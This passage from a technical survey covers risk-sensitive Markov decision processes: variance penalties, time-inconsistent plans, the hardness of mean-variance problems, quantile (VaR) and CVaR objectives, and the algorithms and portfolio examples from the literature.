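Satia (1978), in *Mean Variance Optimality Criteria for Discounted Markov Decision Process*, was already considering such criteria, and a few earlier writers had used variance to choose among policies that tied for the best mean. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to compute the variance of the discounted return under any stationary policy. Write $v(s)$ for the policy's average return from state $s$ and $V(s)$ for the variance of that return. When the reward depends only on the state and action,

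$$V(s)=\theta(s)+\gamma^2\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,V(s')$$

where $\theta(s)$ is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $v(s')$ over the possible next states. The equation has the same form as the one for the average return, with $\theta$ in place of the reward. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random amount by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. The agent solves one set of linear equations for $v$ and then another for $V$.

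Sobel works through a case with three states and $\gamma=0.5$. The first state gives a reward of 10 at every step, forever, and is worth 20. The second gives 1.5 at every step, forever, and is worth 3. In the third, the agent can take 1.5 and move to the second state, for a guaranteed total of 3, or it can wait, with no reward and a 0.2 probability of moving to the first state at each step. Waiting has an average return of 3.33. Its $\theta$ is 11.11, and since the agent stays in the third state with probability 0.8, $V=11.11+0.25\times0.8\,V$, which gives a variance of 13.89. Waiting returns 0.33 more on average, so it is better only if the penalty $c$ is below 0.024.

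We can't treat $\theta$ as an ordinary reward when searching for the best policy, because it depends on $v$, and so on everything the agent does afterwards. Changing the action in one state changes $\theta$ in the states that lead to it.

Sobel gives a small counterexample, again with $\gamma=0.5$. A good state pays 1 per step forever, so it is worth 2, and a poor state pays nothing. From the poor state, the agent can plan to move to the good state at the next step, which is worth 1, or to stay forever, which is worth 0. Both outcomes are certain, so neither plan has any variance. Suppose each plan instead follows the same risky step, which leads to the good state with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent in the poor state. The variance is then 0.0625 with the first plan and 0.25 with the second. Policy improvement relies on the assumption that if two continuations are equal from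 every state, they remain equal when the same step precedes them. Sobel concluded that one could still run policy improvement with a variance penalty, but should doubt that it would stop or that its last policy would be the best one.

The equations can guide a search if $\theta$ does not depend on the policy. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, does this by fixing the average return from every state at a given value $\lambda(s)$ and minimising the variance among the policies that achieve it. The permitted actions in state $s$ are then those for which $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\lambda(s')=\lambda(s)$, so the agent can choose among them state by state. Ordinary policy iteration finds a policy with the least variance from all states at once. The old practice of breaking ties by variance works for the same reason. But two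 actions rarely give exactly the same average return unless the problem has some symmetry, so there is often no choice left.

### The spread between branches

Sobel's equation is a form of the law of total variance. If $S_1$ is the state after the first step, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid S_1)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid S_1]\big)$$

The first term is the average variance within branches, and the second is the spread between the branches' averages. Once the agent reaches a branch, the second term is gone, which is why the variance penalty made the agent change its plan in the first section's tree.

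Suppose an agent with $c=0.3$ faces a fair coin flip. Heads gives it 10. Tails takes it to a state where it can accept 0 for sure or take a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10.

| Plan for tails | Mean | Variance within branches | Variance between branches | Score at start | Score on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 1.875 | −2.5 |
| Sure 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 | −2.5 | 0 |

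At the start, the gamble has a higher mean and a lower total variance, so the agent plans to gamble whatever the size of the penalty. After tails, the gamble offers 5 more on average but incurs a penalty of $0.3\times25=7.5$, so the agent takes the sure 0. This reversal happens for any $c$ above 0.2.

### Turning down free gains

In this example, the agent on the tails branch turns down a gamble that cannot lose, like the agent in the first section that declined a free ticket. An agent that refuses such a gamble may accept one with a smaller prize. With $c=0.2$, an agent refuses a 10% chance of 10 with nothing to lose, which has mean 1 and variance 9 and so scores $1-1.8=-0.8$, but it accepts a 10% chance of 5, which scores 0.05. It refuses the larger prize because the variance grows with the square of the prize, while the mean grows only in proportion to the prize.

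Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that in sequential problems an agent that has done unexpectedly well early on may seek losses later to keep the variance down. For instance, suppose the agent with $c=0.2$ can throw away any part of the prize of 10 if it wins. Its best plan at the start is to keep 2.78 and discard the rest, which scores 0.14. Once it has won, nothing remains uncertain, so an agent that recomputes its score keeps all 10. Here the change of plan is clearly an improvement.

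In some tasks a surplus is as bad as a shortfall. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants the components to be similar. When more is better, variance is at best a stand-in for the risk of bad outcomes.

### How hard the exact problem is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis asked how much computation it takes to decide whether some policy for a run of fixed length gives a total reward with a mean of at least $\lambda$ and a variance of at most $v$. They first compared policies that may use only the state and the time, policies that may also use the running total of reward, and policies that may use the full history. They considered each class with and without random choices.

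Remembering the running total can help an agent reduce variance. In one of their examples, the agent can leave at once with nothing or take two steps. The first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at the second the agent chooses a payment of 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first payment can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that its total is always 1. If it sees only the state and the time, it can achieve zero variance only by leaving with nothing.

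Random choices can also help. With a variance limit of 0.5, an agent choosing between a sure 0 and an action with mean 1 and variance 1 cannot always take the second action, but it can take it with probability 0.25, for a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.4375. This advantage comes from the hard limit. Under a penalty, the score is a convex function of the probabilities with which the agent mixes its plans, so a mixture never beats the best plan in it. Once random choices are allowed, the agent needs to know only the state, the time and the running total.

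Their main theorem is that the decision problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every instance in time polynomial in the length of its description would also solve a large class of puzzles for which nobody has found such a method. The proof takes one of these puzzles, whether whole numbers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ can be split into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into an MDP. Half the time, the run ends with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states and in the $i$-th chooses to gain $r_i$ or lose $r_i$. Since 0 is always one possible return, the variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, which requires an even split. Even deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is therefore hard. The same construction shows that the problem with a variance penalty is hard, because with $c$ above 2 the best score is 0 if an even split exists and negative if it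 does not.

The theorem is a weaker objection to variance than it seems, because an agent with an ordinary expected-utility objective, minimising the average of $R^2$, would face the same puzzle in this MDP. The puzzle is hard because the number of different running totals can double with every step.

The result is stronger for policies that see only the state and the time, since the problem stays hard even when every reward is $+1$ or $-1$. Mannor and Tsitsiklis encode a logic puzzle in which each of $m$ clauses lists three true-or-false conditions, at least one of which must hold. Chance picks a clause, and the agent picks one of its conditions, collects $+1$ or $-1$, and moves to a state shared by every clause that mentions the same variable. There it must choose the opposite payment without knowing where it came from, so its fixed choice amounts to a truth value for that variable. This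 MDP is trivial for an agent that keeps a running total, since it only has to cancel the reward it just received.

Tracking the total reward so far also makes approximation possible. If rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$ and the run has $T$ steps, there are at most $2KT+1$ possible totals. The mean and the average square of the final total are both linear in the probabilities of reaching each combination of state and total. A linear programme can therefore determine whether some policy has a given mean and a variance of at most $v$, in time polynomial in $K$. To approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance, Mannor and Tsitsiklis round any rewards that are not whole numbers to a fine scale, then solve such programmes on a fine grid of means. This gives the least variance for a required mean, up to a chosen error in the variance and a chosen shift in the mean. They knew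 of no efficient way to remove the shift, because the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set.

### Penalising each step

Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, penalised variability in the stream of rewards instead of the variance of their total. In the long-run version of such a criterion, the relevant quantities are the fractions of time $x(s,a)$ that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The per-step variance is

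$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)^2-\Big(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The programme has only one variable per state-action pair because it does not need to track a running total. However, the squared mean makes it nonlinear, so a standard solver may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a larger change would.

The larger drawback is that the agent now minimises per-step variance instead of the variance of its total reward. The previous section described a process with two states, with rewards of 1 and 0 per step, that stays in its current state with probability $p$. Its per-step variance is 0.25 for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Over a long run, the variance of the total reward is about nine times larger at $p=0.9$ than at $p=0.5$, because good and bad spells last longer, but the per-step penalty is the same. The per-step penalty also applies to a process that strictly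 alternates between rewards of 0 and 2, although its total is almost certain.

Baykal-Gursoy and Ross (1992) distinguish the expected time-average variability from the time-average expected variability and note that the two generally differ. For example, if one coin toss decides whether an agent gets 0 forever or 2 forever, the rewards are constant within each run but vary between runs.

### The committed investor's target

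A way to penalise the variance of the total uses a simple property of averages. The average squared distance from a number $y$ is $\mathrm{Var}(R)+(\mathbb{E}[R]-y)^2$, which is smallest when $y$ is the mean. Hence

$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}[R]-c\,\mathrm{Var}(R)\big\}=\max_y\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[R-c(R-y)^2\big]$$

For a fixed $y$, the inner problem is to maximise expected utility, which the agent can do step by step if it keeps a running total. The number $y$ has the same role as the threshold $z$ in CVaR. In the coin example, the best value is $y=7.5$. An agent that keeps this value after tails values the gamble at $-4.375$ and the certain payoff of 0 at $-16.875$, so it gambles as planned. An agent that recomputes the variance after tails also chooses a new $y$, and decides not to gamble.

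The utility function $R-c(R-y)^2$ increases with the return $R$ only up to $y+1/(2c)$. With $c=0.2$ and a mean of $y=0.28$, that point is 2.78, which explains why the agent discards the prize. Designers can check whether any possible return exceeds the mean by more than $1/(2c)$. If none does, the committed agent has no reason to throw reward away.

Li and Ng (2000) used an equivalent device, which they called embedding, to solve the multi-period portfolio problem. They replaced the criterion with a weighted sum of expected final wealth and expected squared final wealth, which dynamic programming can handle, and then found the weight that also solves the original problem. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, derive the same closed form from the equation above. With wealth $s_t$, riskless growth factor $e$ and $T$ periods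 in all, the amounts to hold in the risky securities are

$$\Big(\frac{y+1/(2c)}{e^{\,T-t-1}}-e\,s_t\Big)k$$

where the vector $k$ depends only on the means and covariances of the returns. The investor aims at a fixed final wealth of $y+1/(2c)$ and bets in proportion to its distance from that target. It bets more after losses and less after gains. If its wealth overshoots, the sign flips and it bets against securities that it expects to do well, which is the loss-seeking that Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe. The target depends on the wealth at the start, so an investor that solved the problem afresh each period would keep moving it.

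Xia and Yu repeat Li and Ng's example of four periods, a riskless return of 4% and three risky securities with expected returns of 16.2%, 24.6% and 22.8%. With $c=2$ and a starting wealth of 1, the optimal plan has a mean final wealth of 10.1, and the formula implies a standard deviation of about 1.5. Under this plan, the investor first borrows about 25.5 and puts about 26.5 into the risky securities. After one period, the investor's wealth has a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 4.0, so a result one and a half standard deviations below average leaves the investor with nothing. The investor must then make still larger bets, which assumes that someone will lend the money. The final variance is low because the criterion depends only on final wealth.

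### The sophisticated investor's plan

A sophisticated investor rules out plans that they would later abandon. In *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation*, Basak and Chabakauri (2010) used dynamic programming to find such an investor's portfolio in markets where the investor may be unable to hedge every risk. They note that earlier work found portfolios only for investors who were myopic or committed to their first plan.

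The law of total variance supplies the recursion. Suppose the agent's later choices are settled, and let $m(s')$ be the mean of the remaining return from $s'$ and $J(s')$ its mean minus $c$ times its variance. Without discounting, an action's score now is

$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[J(s')\big]-c\,\mathrm{Var}\big(m(s')\big)$$

The last term accounts for the spread between branches, which $J$ leaves out. The agent works backwards, choosing the best action at each state and recording both $J$ and $m$. In the coin example, the tails branch has $J=m=0$ and the heads branch has $J=m=10$, so the tree is worth $5-0.3\times25=-2.5$. This agent would therefore take a certain 0 over the coin toss, while a committed agent would toss.

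In the portfolio problem, when returns are independent from one period to the next, the recursion gives risky holdings that do not depend on wealth. In the last period the investor holds the amount given by Markowitz's rule, and in earlier periods slightly less, because earlier gains grow at the riskless rate. With the securities in Li and Ng's example, the sophisticated investor starts with about 1.8 in risky holdings and the committed investor with 26.5. Evaluated at the start, the sophisticated plan scores about 1.9, the committed plan 5.7, and holding only the riskless security 1.17.

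The recursion guarantees a plan that the investor will never want to depart from, but that plan's score at the start is much lower than the committed investor's. Most of the committed investor's advantage comes from enormous bets that it must keep increasing after bad results. A designer who doubted the estimated returns, or whether enough credit would be available, could reasonably prefer the plan with the lower score.

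### Searching for the target

Outside linear models such as the portfolio problem, the remaining difficulty is finding $y$. For each policy, the score is a quadratic function of $y$ with one peak, but the best policy changes with $y$, so the best score as a function of $y$ can have many peaks.

Xia and Yu's algorithm sets $y$ to the mean return of the current policy, finds the best policy for that $y$ by dynamic programming on the state and the running total, and repeats until nothing changes. No round lowers the score. They prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds at a local optimum, which is global if the states and actions form convex sets and both the transitions and the rewards are linear in them. In the portfolio example, five starting values of $y$ between 2 and 20 all led to 10.1. In an inventory problem, the algorithm found only local optima.

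A local optimum can be very poor. Suppose an agent with $c=0.3$ chooses once between a sure 0 and a sure 5. If the algorithm starts from the policy of taking 0, it sets $y=0$. The sure 5 then scores $5-0.3\times25=-2.5$ and the sure 0 scores 0, so the algorithm stops at 0, even though neither option has any variance and 5 is better. No small change to the policy helps, because taking the 5 only occasionally would add a variance penalty larger than the gain in the mean. Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps from sampled runs, can get stuck too.

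Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to rule this out for the per-step variance. The true score of any policy with mean $\mu$ exceeds its score at $y$ by $c(y-\mu)^2$. Suppose the best policy for some $y$ has mean $\mu^*$. A policy whose mean is no further from $y$ than $\mu^*$ has no higher true score, because it scores no higher at $y$ and the amount added is no larger. The algorithm can therefore discard all means within $|y-\mu^*|$ of $y$. It then sets $y$ to the midpoint of a remaining interval and repeats until no interval remains. In the example of the two sure amounts, starting from $y=2.5$ selects the sure 5 and discards every mean from 0 to 5.

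Xia and Ma's algorithm always finds the global optimum, but with $D$ deterministic stationary policies it may have to solve up to $2D+1$ standard MDPs, which is more work than evaluating all $D$ policies one by one. It did far better in practice. For a warehouse that holds up to four units, with 120 policies and $c=10$, it found the best score, $-4.50$, in six rounds. A local method sometimes stopped at $-5.38$ or $-6.38$, and the gap between its results and the optimum widened as the warehouse grew.

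The elimination step uses only the formula for the average squared distance from $y$, which also holds for the variance of the total return. The step could therefore be combined with Xia and Yu's dynamic programme, but the bound would then have to count policies that depend on the running total, and there are far more of those.

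## Quantile and probability-of-target objectives, from 1995

Instead of penalising spread, a designer can ask the agent to reach a certain level of reward. One way is to set a target $z$ and have the agent maximise the probability that its return reaches the target, $\mathbb{P}(R\ge z)$. The other is to set an acceptable probability of failure $\alpha$ and have the agent maximise the level that its return reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$, which is VaR at $\alpha$. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a physician who maximises the 0.1 quantile of a patient's improvement, the amount the patient has at least a 90% chance of gaining.

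Hau and colleagues credit Filar, Krass and Ross (1995) with an early algorithm for a quantile of the long-run average reward. Rewards from any finite period don't affect this average, so the agent doesn't need a running total. It only has to reach a part of the process where it can sustain the target. When the objective covers the total reward of a run, earlier rewards matter, and Hau and colleagues list Wu and Lin (1999) among the papers that add them to the state.

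### The distance still to go

Maximising the probability of reaching a fixed target is an expected-utility problem, with a utility of 1 for any return of at least $z$ and 0 for any other. The agent therefore keeps to its plan, and the only part of the history it needs is how much more it must collect. Write $F_n(s,y)$ for the highest probability of collecting at least $y$ over $n$ steps from state $s$. With no steps left, this is 1 if $y\le0$ and 0 otherwise. Before that,

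$$F_n(s,y)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,F_{n-1}\Big(s',\frac{y-r(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big)$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining distance in the next step's units, so the agent need not track the accumulated discount separately.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity, with its sign reversed, the agent's "stock", and let the designer choose its starting value. They trained a single agent to play the Atari game Pong and could then obtain various specific scores by changing that value.

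The best action in a given state can depend on how much more the agent needs to reach its target. Suppose an agent wants a total of at least 10. Its first step pays 6 or 2 with equal chance and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between a safe payment of 4 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. An agent with 6 takes the safe payment, which gets it to 10 for certain. An agent with 2 would finish on 6 if it played safe, so it gambles and reaches 12 with probability 0.3. This plan succeeds with probability 0.65, against 0.5 for always playing safe and 0.3 for always gambling. The gamble pays only 3 on average, so an agent that maximised the mean would never take it.

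Once the target is out of reach, this objective gives the agent no reason to limit its losses. If the target were 13, an agent with 2 could not reach it and would be indifferent between the safe payment and the gamble. The agent also gains nothing from exceeding the target. A designer can add a rule that breaks ties by the mean return, but the rule has no effect when even a tiny chance of success remains.

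### From targets to quantiles

A plan has a VaR of at least $z$ at level $\alpha$ exactly when it reaches $z$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If $p^*(z)$ is the highest probability with which any plan reaches $z$, then

$$\max_\pi\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup\{z:\ p^*(z)\ge1-\alpha\}$$

So an agent can maximise a quantile by solving the target problem for many targets and keeping the highest one that it can reach often enough. In the example, this gives:

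| Target | Plan | Highest probability | Risk levels at which this is the best VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Play safe if behind | 1 | Below 0.35 |
| 10 | Gamble only if behind | 0.65 | From 0.35 to below 0.7 |
| 12 | Always gamble | 0.3 | From 0.7 to below 0.85 |
| 16 | Gamble if ahead | 0.15 | From 0.85 to below 1 |

Since $p^*$ never increases as the target increases, the agent can search by repeated halving, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand possible targets. Choosing among plans at random does not help, because a mixture's success probability is an average of the success probabilities of its plans.

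As with the threshold in CVaR, an agent follows its plan if it keeps its first target but may depart from the plan if it recomputes the quantile. At a risk level of 0.35, the best plan in the example is to gamble only if behind, which gives a VaR of 10. An agent with 2 that recomputes VaR at 0.35 gets 2 for the gamble and 6 for the safe payment, so it plays safe. An agent that does this finishes on 6 half the time, so its VaR at the start is 6 rather than 10.

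### Losses below the quantile

In the first section's two-branch tree, an agent that maximises VaR at 0.1 plans to gamble in the bad branch, because VaR at the start is 0 with the gamble and $-50$ with the safe option. Once it reaches that branch, it plays safe, because VaR there is $-100$ with the gamble and $-50$ with the safe option. The same reversal occurs at any risk level from 0.08 up to, but not including, 0.2. At 0.2, the whole bad branch falls within the fraction of outcomes that VaR excludes, so at the start the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

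VaR's insensitivity to the size of those losses is more dangerous in an objective than in a report, because an agent can raise its score by making rare losses larger. Suppose an agent that maximizes VaR at 0.1 can bet on fair coin tosses, starting with a stake of 1, doubling it after each loss, and stopping after one win or four losses. It gains 1 with probability 15/16 and loses 15 with probability 1/16, for a mean of 0. Its VaR is 1, so it prefers betting to doing nothing, which scores 0. Multiplying every stake by a million raises its VaR to a million and its possible loss to 15 million. Without a limit on stakes, there is no best plan, because larger bets always score higher. CVaR at 0.1 gives the original bets a score of $-9$, so an agent that maximizes CVaR declines them.

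### Sharing out the risk level

The agent can also find the best quantile by working backwards through the tree, as it would for the mean, if it lets the risk level differ between branches. Suppose the next step leads to branch $i$ with probability $p_i$. The decomposition is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{q}\ \min_i\ \mathrm{VaR}_{q_i}(R\mid i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i p_i q_i\le\alpha,\quad 0\le q_i\le1$$

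Here $q_i$ is the probability of failure that the agent accepts in branch $i$. The constraint keeps the overall probability of failure at or below $\alpha$. If $q_i=1$, the agent accepts any outcome in that branch, so the branch's VaR counts as infinite and drops out of the minimum.

Li and colleagues introduced a recursion of this form, and Hau and colleagues gave a corrected proof. It has two directions:

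- Let $z$ be the overall VaR and set each $q_i$ to the probability that the return falls below $z$ in branch $i$. The weighted sum of these probabilities is the overall probability of falling below $z$, which is at most $\alpha$, so the shares are allowed. Every branch then has a VaR of at least $z$ at its own level, and so does the minimum.
- Take any allowed shares and let $m$ be the minimum they give. In each branch, the return falls below $m$ with probability at most $q_i$. The overall probability of falling below $m$ is therefore at most $\alpha$, so the overall VaR is at least $m$.

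To choose actions as well, the agent maximises both sides over its policies. The right-hand side is then a maximum over policies of a maximum over shares, and two maximisations can always change places. With the shares fixed, the agent can choose separately in each branch, because raising every branch's VaR as far as possible also raises the minimum. This gives the recursion

$$V_n(s,\alpha)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{q}\min_{s'}V_{n-1}(s',q_{s'})\Big\}$$

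with the constraint $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_{s'}\le\alpha$. With no steps left, the value is 0 for $\alpha<1$ and infinite for $\alpha=1$. The matching formula for CVaR minimises over the shares, and exchanging that minimum with the maximum over policies can give a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues find the best shares with a greedy procedure. It starts with every $q_i$ at zero and repeatedly raises the level of the branch with the lowest value until that value improves. In the example, the branch where the agent is behind has a value of 6 at levels below 0.7 and 12 at levels of 0.7 or more. The branch where it is ahead has values of 10 and 16 over the same ranges. The procedure first raises the behind branch to 0.7, which uses $0.5\times0.7=0.35$ of the overall risk level and lifts the minimum from 6 to 10. Raising the other branch to 0.7 brings the total used to 0.7 and the minimum to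 12. Giving up on the behind branch, by raising its level to 1, uses another 0.15 and lifts the minimum to 16. The procedure therefore finds all the thresholds in the table of targets in one pass.

At an overall level of 0.35, the agent accepts a 0.7 probability of failure if it is behind and none if it is ahead. Li and colleagues describe the current risk level as a summary of the whole history. Good early results lower it and make the agent cautious, while poor ones raise it and make the agent bold. The risk level contains the same information as the distance to go, since each distance has a lowest risk level at which the agent can cover it, but it is more practical because it always lies between 0 and 1. In the two-branch tree with an overall level of 0.1, the agent can use a level of 0.5 in the bad branch, where the gamble has a VaR of 0, so the agent gambles as planned.

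The method has to store a value for every risk level. If rewards are whole numbers, each state's value changes at no more risk levels than there are possible reward totals. Otherwise the number of changes can grow exponentially with the length of the run, so Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing values at a fixed set of risk levels, for example 10,000 of them.

They also argue that quantiles are time-consistent in a modified sense. If one process has quantiles at least as high as another's at every risk level after every possible first step, it also has quantiles at least as high at the start. This is true, but the condition is so strong that the same holds for CVaR and every other monotone, law-invariant measure. The result does not help an agent that keeps one risk level and compares its options again at each step.

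### Which quantile

For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. The lower quantile at 0.5 is 0, the smallest x for which the payment is at most x with probability at least 0.5. The upper quantile is 1, the largest x for which the payment is below x with probability at most 0.5. VaR, as defined in the first section, is the upper quantile.

Li and colleagues stated their objective as the lower quantile, but their formula computes the upper one, as Hau and colleagues showed. On the coin, the formula lets the agent give up on tails, because this uses exactly 0.5 of the risk level. Only heads is left, so the formula returns 1, although the lower quantile is 0. Hau and colleagues' version for the lower quantile requires the weighted sum of the shares to be strictly less than $\alpha$, so the agent can no longer give up on tails and the answer is 0.

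The two quantiles differ only when a cumulative probability exactly equals the risk level, but this is common in small models with round numbers. In the example with the safe payment and the gamble, the best upper quantile at 0.35 is 10 and the best lower quantile is 6. The best action when the agent is behind also differs between the two objectives.

### Quantiles as a diagnostic

One pass gives the best value at every risk level, so Li and colleagues propose comparing these values with the quantiles of the policy that maximises the mean. A small gap suggests that that policy is good enough. In three randomly generated problems, a player on a line of cells chose whether to stay and collect a reward or move at random. The gap was large for all quantiles below the median in one problem, and small or confined to the lowest quantiles in the other two. The comparison can exaggerate what an agent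 stands to gain, because achieving the best value at each quantile may require a different policy.

They also applied the method to deciding when women with HIV in the United States should start antiretroviral therapy, which protects the immune system but may raise the risk of heart disease. The model measured results in quality-adjusted years of life and allowed a decision every six months. For a 60-year-old with a CD4 cell count of 200, a measure of immune strength, the best action was to wait under the more risk-averse objective and to start at once under a less risk-averse one. The recommendations were unstable near the points where the best action changed, so a doctor should not give much weight to a single change in the recommendation.

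### Learning a quantile policy from experience

The recursion needs the transition probabilities to share out the risk level, and a learning agent usually does not know them. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, remove this requirement by drawing the next risk level $u$ at random, uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$Q_n(s,\alpha,a)=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{n-1}(s',u,a')\Big]$$

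The VaR here is taken over both $s'$ and $u$. Evaluating a quantile curve at a uniformly random level gives a random draw from the distribution it describes. In the example, the best quantile curves for the two branches therefore give totals of 6, 10, 12 and 16 with probabilities 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The quantiles of this mixture match those in the table of targets.

An agent can estimate a quantile from samples by moving its estimate up by $\alpha$ times a step size after each sample above it, and down by $1-\alpha$ times the step size after each sample below it. The two movements balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples lie below the estimate. VaR-Q-learning, a method by Hau and colleagues, does this for every state, action, number of steps left and risk level on a grid. For each observed transition, it averages the adjustments over all the risk levels the agent might have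 in the next state. To act, the agent subtracts the reward it just received from the value it was aiming for, divides by $\gamma$, and finds the lowest risk level at which it can still obtain the result.

Rounding risk levels down or up to the grid gives a lower or an upper bound on the best VaR, respectively, and the policy built from the lower bound achieves at least that bound. A second approximation is needed because quantiles are not always unique. On the fair coin, any estimate between 0 and 1 balances the adjustments, so the estimates might not settle. To make the solution unique, Hau and colleagues add a small curvature $\kappa$ to the loss function behind the adjustments. They prove that the estimates then converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps updating every entry with suitably shrinking steps. The limit solves a modified recursion that is close to the original when $\kappa$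 is small. They do not prove convergence for $\kappa=0$.

The first policies tested were computed on a grid of 4,096 levels. The table gives the 25% quantile of the discounted return over 10,000 simulated runs for five of the seven tasks. The distributional method learns the whole distribution of returns but applies the same risk level in every state. Nested VaR applies the quantile one step at a time.

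| Task | Shared risk level | Distributional VaR | Nested VaR | Maximising the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.20 | −86.10 | −9.72 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −18.21 | −20.00 | −2.95 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 |
| Second inventory problem | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 957.45 |
| River swim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |

Sharing out the risk level gave the best result on five of the seven tasks and tied for best on the other two. In machine replacement, gambler's ruin and the second inventory problem, both other quantile methods achieved a lower 25% quantile than an agent that maximised the mean. An agent that optimises a quantile at the wrong risk level can therefore do worse on the target quantile than one that ignores quantiles.

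In the learning tests, with 256 risk levels, the estimates approached the values computed from the known model as the number of samples grew. This happened for every $\kappa$ that Hau and colleagues tried, including 0. To save computation, they left the number of remaining steps out of the learned table, so the tests did not use the theorem's exact algorithm. The theorem covers runs of fixed length with finitely many states and actions, and they leave continuous states and unending runs to later work.

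## Conditional value at risk and why its plans do not last, 1999 to 2011

Financial firms were already using VaR widely when Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, compared it with the margin rules of exchanges and securities regulators. They proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace the general theory of monetary risk measures to this work. If $\rho(X)$ is the score of a return $X$ and higher is better, the properties are:

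- Monotonicity: if $X\ge Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X)\ge\rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(X+a)=\rho(X)+a$ for any fixed amount $a$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda X)=\lambda\rho(X)$ for any $\lambda\ge0$.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\ge\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$.

Hamel requires the first two properties of every risk measure. Superadditivity means that the score for holding two risks together is never worse than the sum of their separate scores, so the measure does not penalise diversification. CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks superadditivity.

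Suppose an agent lends 100. Each borrower independently repays with 5% interest with probability 0.94 and otherwise repays nothing. With one borrower, the probability of a loss is 0.06, so VaR at 0.1 is 5. If the agent splits the money equally between two borrowers, the probability that at least one defaults is 0.116, which exceeds the risk level of 0.1. VaR therefore falls to $-47.5$, although the probability of losing everything drops from 0.06 to 0.0036. An agent that maximises VaR would lend everything to one borrower. CVaR at 0.1, however, rises from $-58$ to about $-49.4$ when the agent splits the money.

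Positive homogeneity is a questionable property when an agent can choose how much to bet. A bet that gains 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 1 has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.2. At a thousand times the size, its CVaR is 1000, so an agent maximizing CVaR would bet as much as the rules allowed, despite a 10% chance of losing its stake. Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, and at $\beta=0.05$ it is highest when the bet is about 16.5 times its original size.

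Every coherent measure is also a worst case. For some set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions,

$$\rho(X)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[X]$$

For CVaR, Hamel defines the set as all distributions that make no event more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was originally. At a risk level of 0.2, an adversary can therefore make any outcome up to five times as likely. The adversary does the most harm by moving all the probability onto the worst fifth of outcomes, and the average of those outcomes is the CVaR.

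### From a tail to a threshold

CVaR is awkward to optimise as an average over a tail, because a change of plan also changes which outcomes are in the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) avoided this difficulty with the formula used in the first section:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_z\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-R)^+\big]\Big\}$$

Raising the threshold $z$ by a small amount increases the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall in every outcome below $z$, which lowers the score by that amount times $\mathbb{P}(R<z)/\alpha$. Raising $z$ therefore increases the score as long as the probability of a return below it is less than $\alpha$, so the best threshold is the VaR. At that threshold, the shortfall term lowers the score from the VaR to the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns.

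For example, suppose a run ends in a disaster worth $-100$ with probability 0.1. Otherwise the agent chooses between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 30 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. At a risk level of 0.2, the best threshold for the safe plan is 10. The only shortfall is 110 in the disaster, so the expected shortfall is $0.1\times110=11$ and the score is $10-5\times11=-45$. The best threshold for the gamble plan is 30, with an expected shortfall of $0.1\times130+0.09\times30=15.7$ and a score of $30-5\times15.7=-48.5$. The agent therefore prefers the safe plan at the start.

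### Reweighting the quantiles

In a distortion measure with weights $\phi$ on the quantiles, the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes has a total weight of

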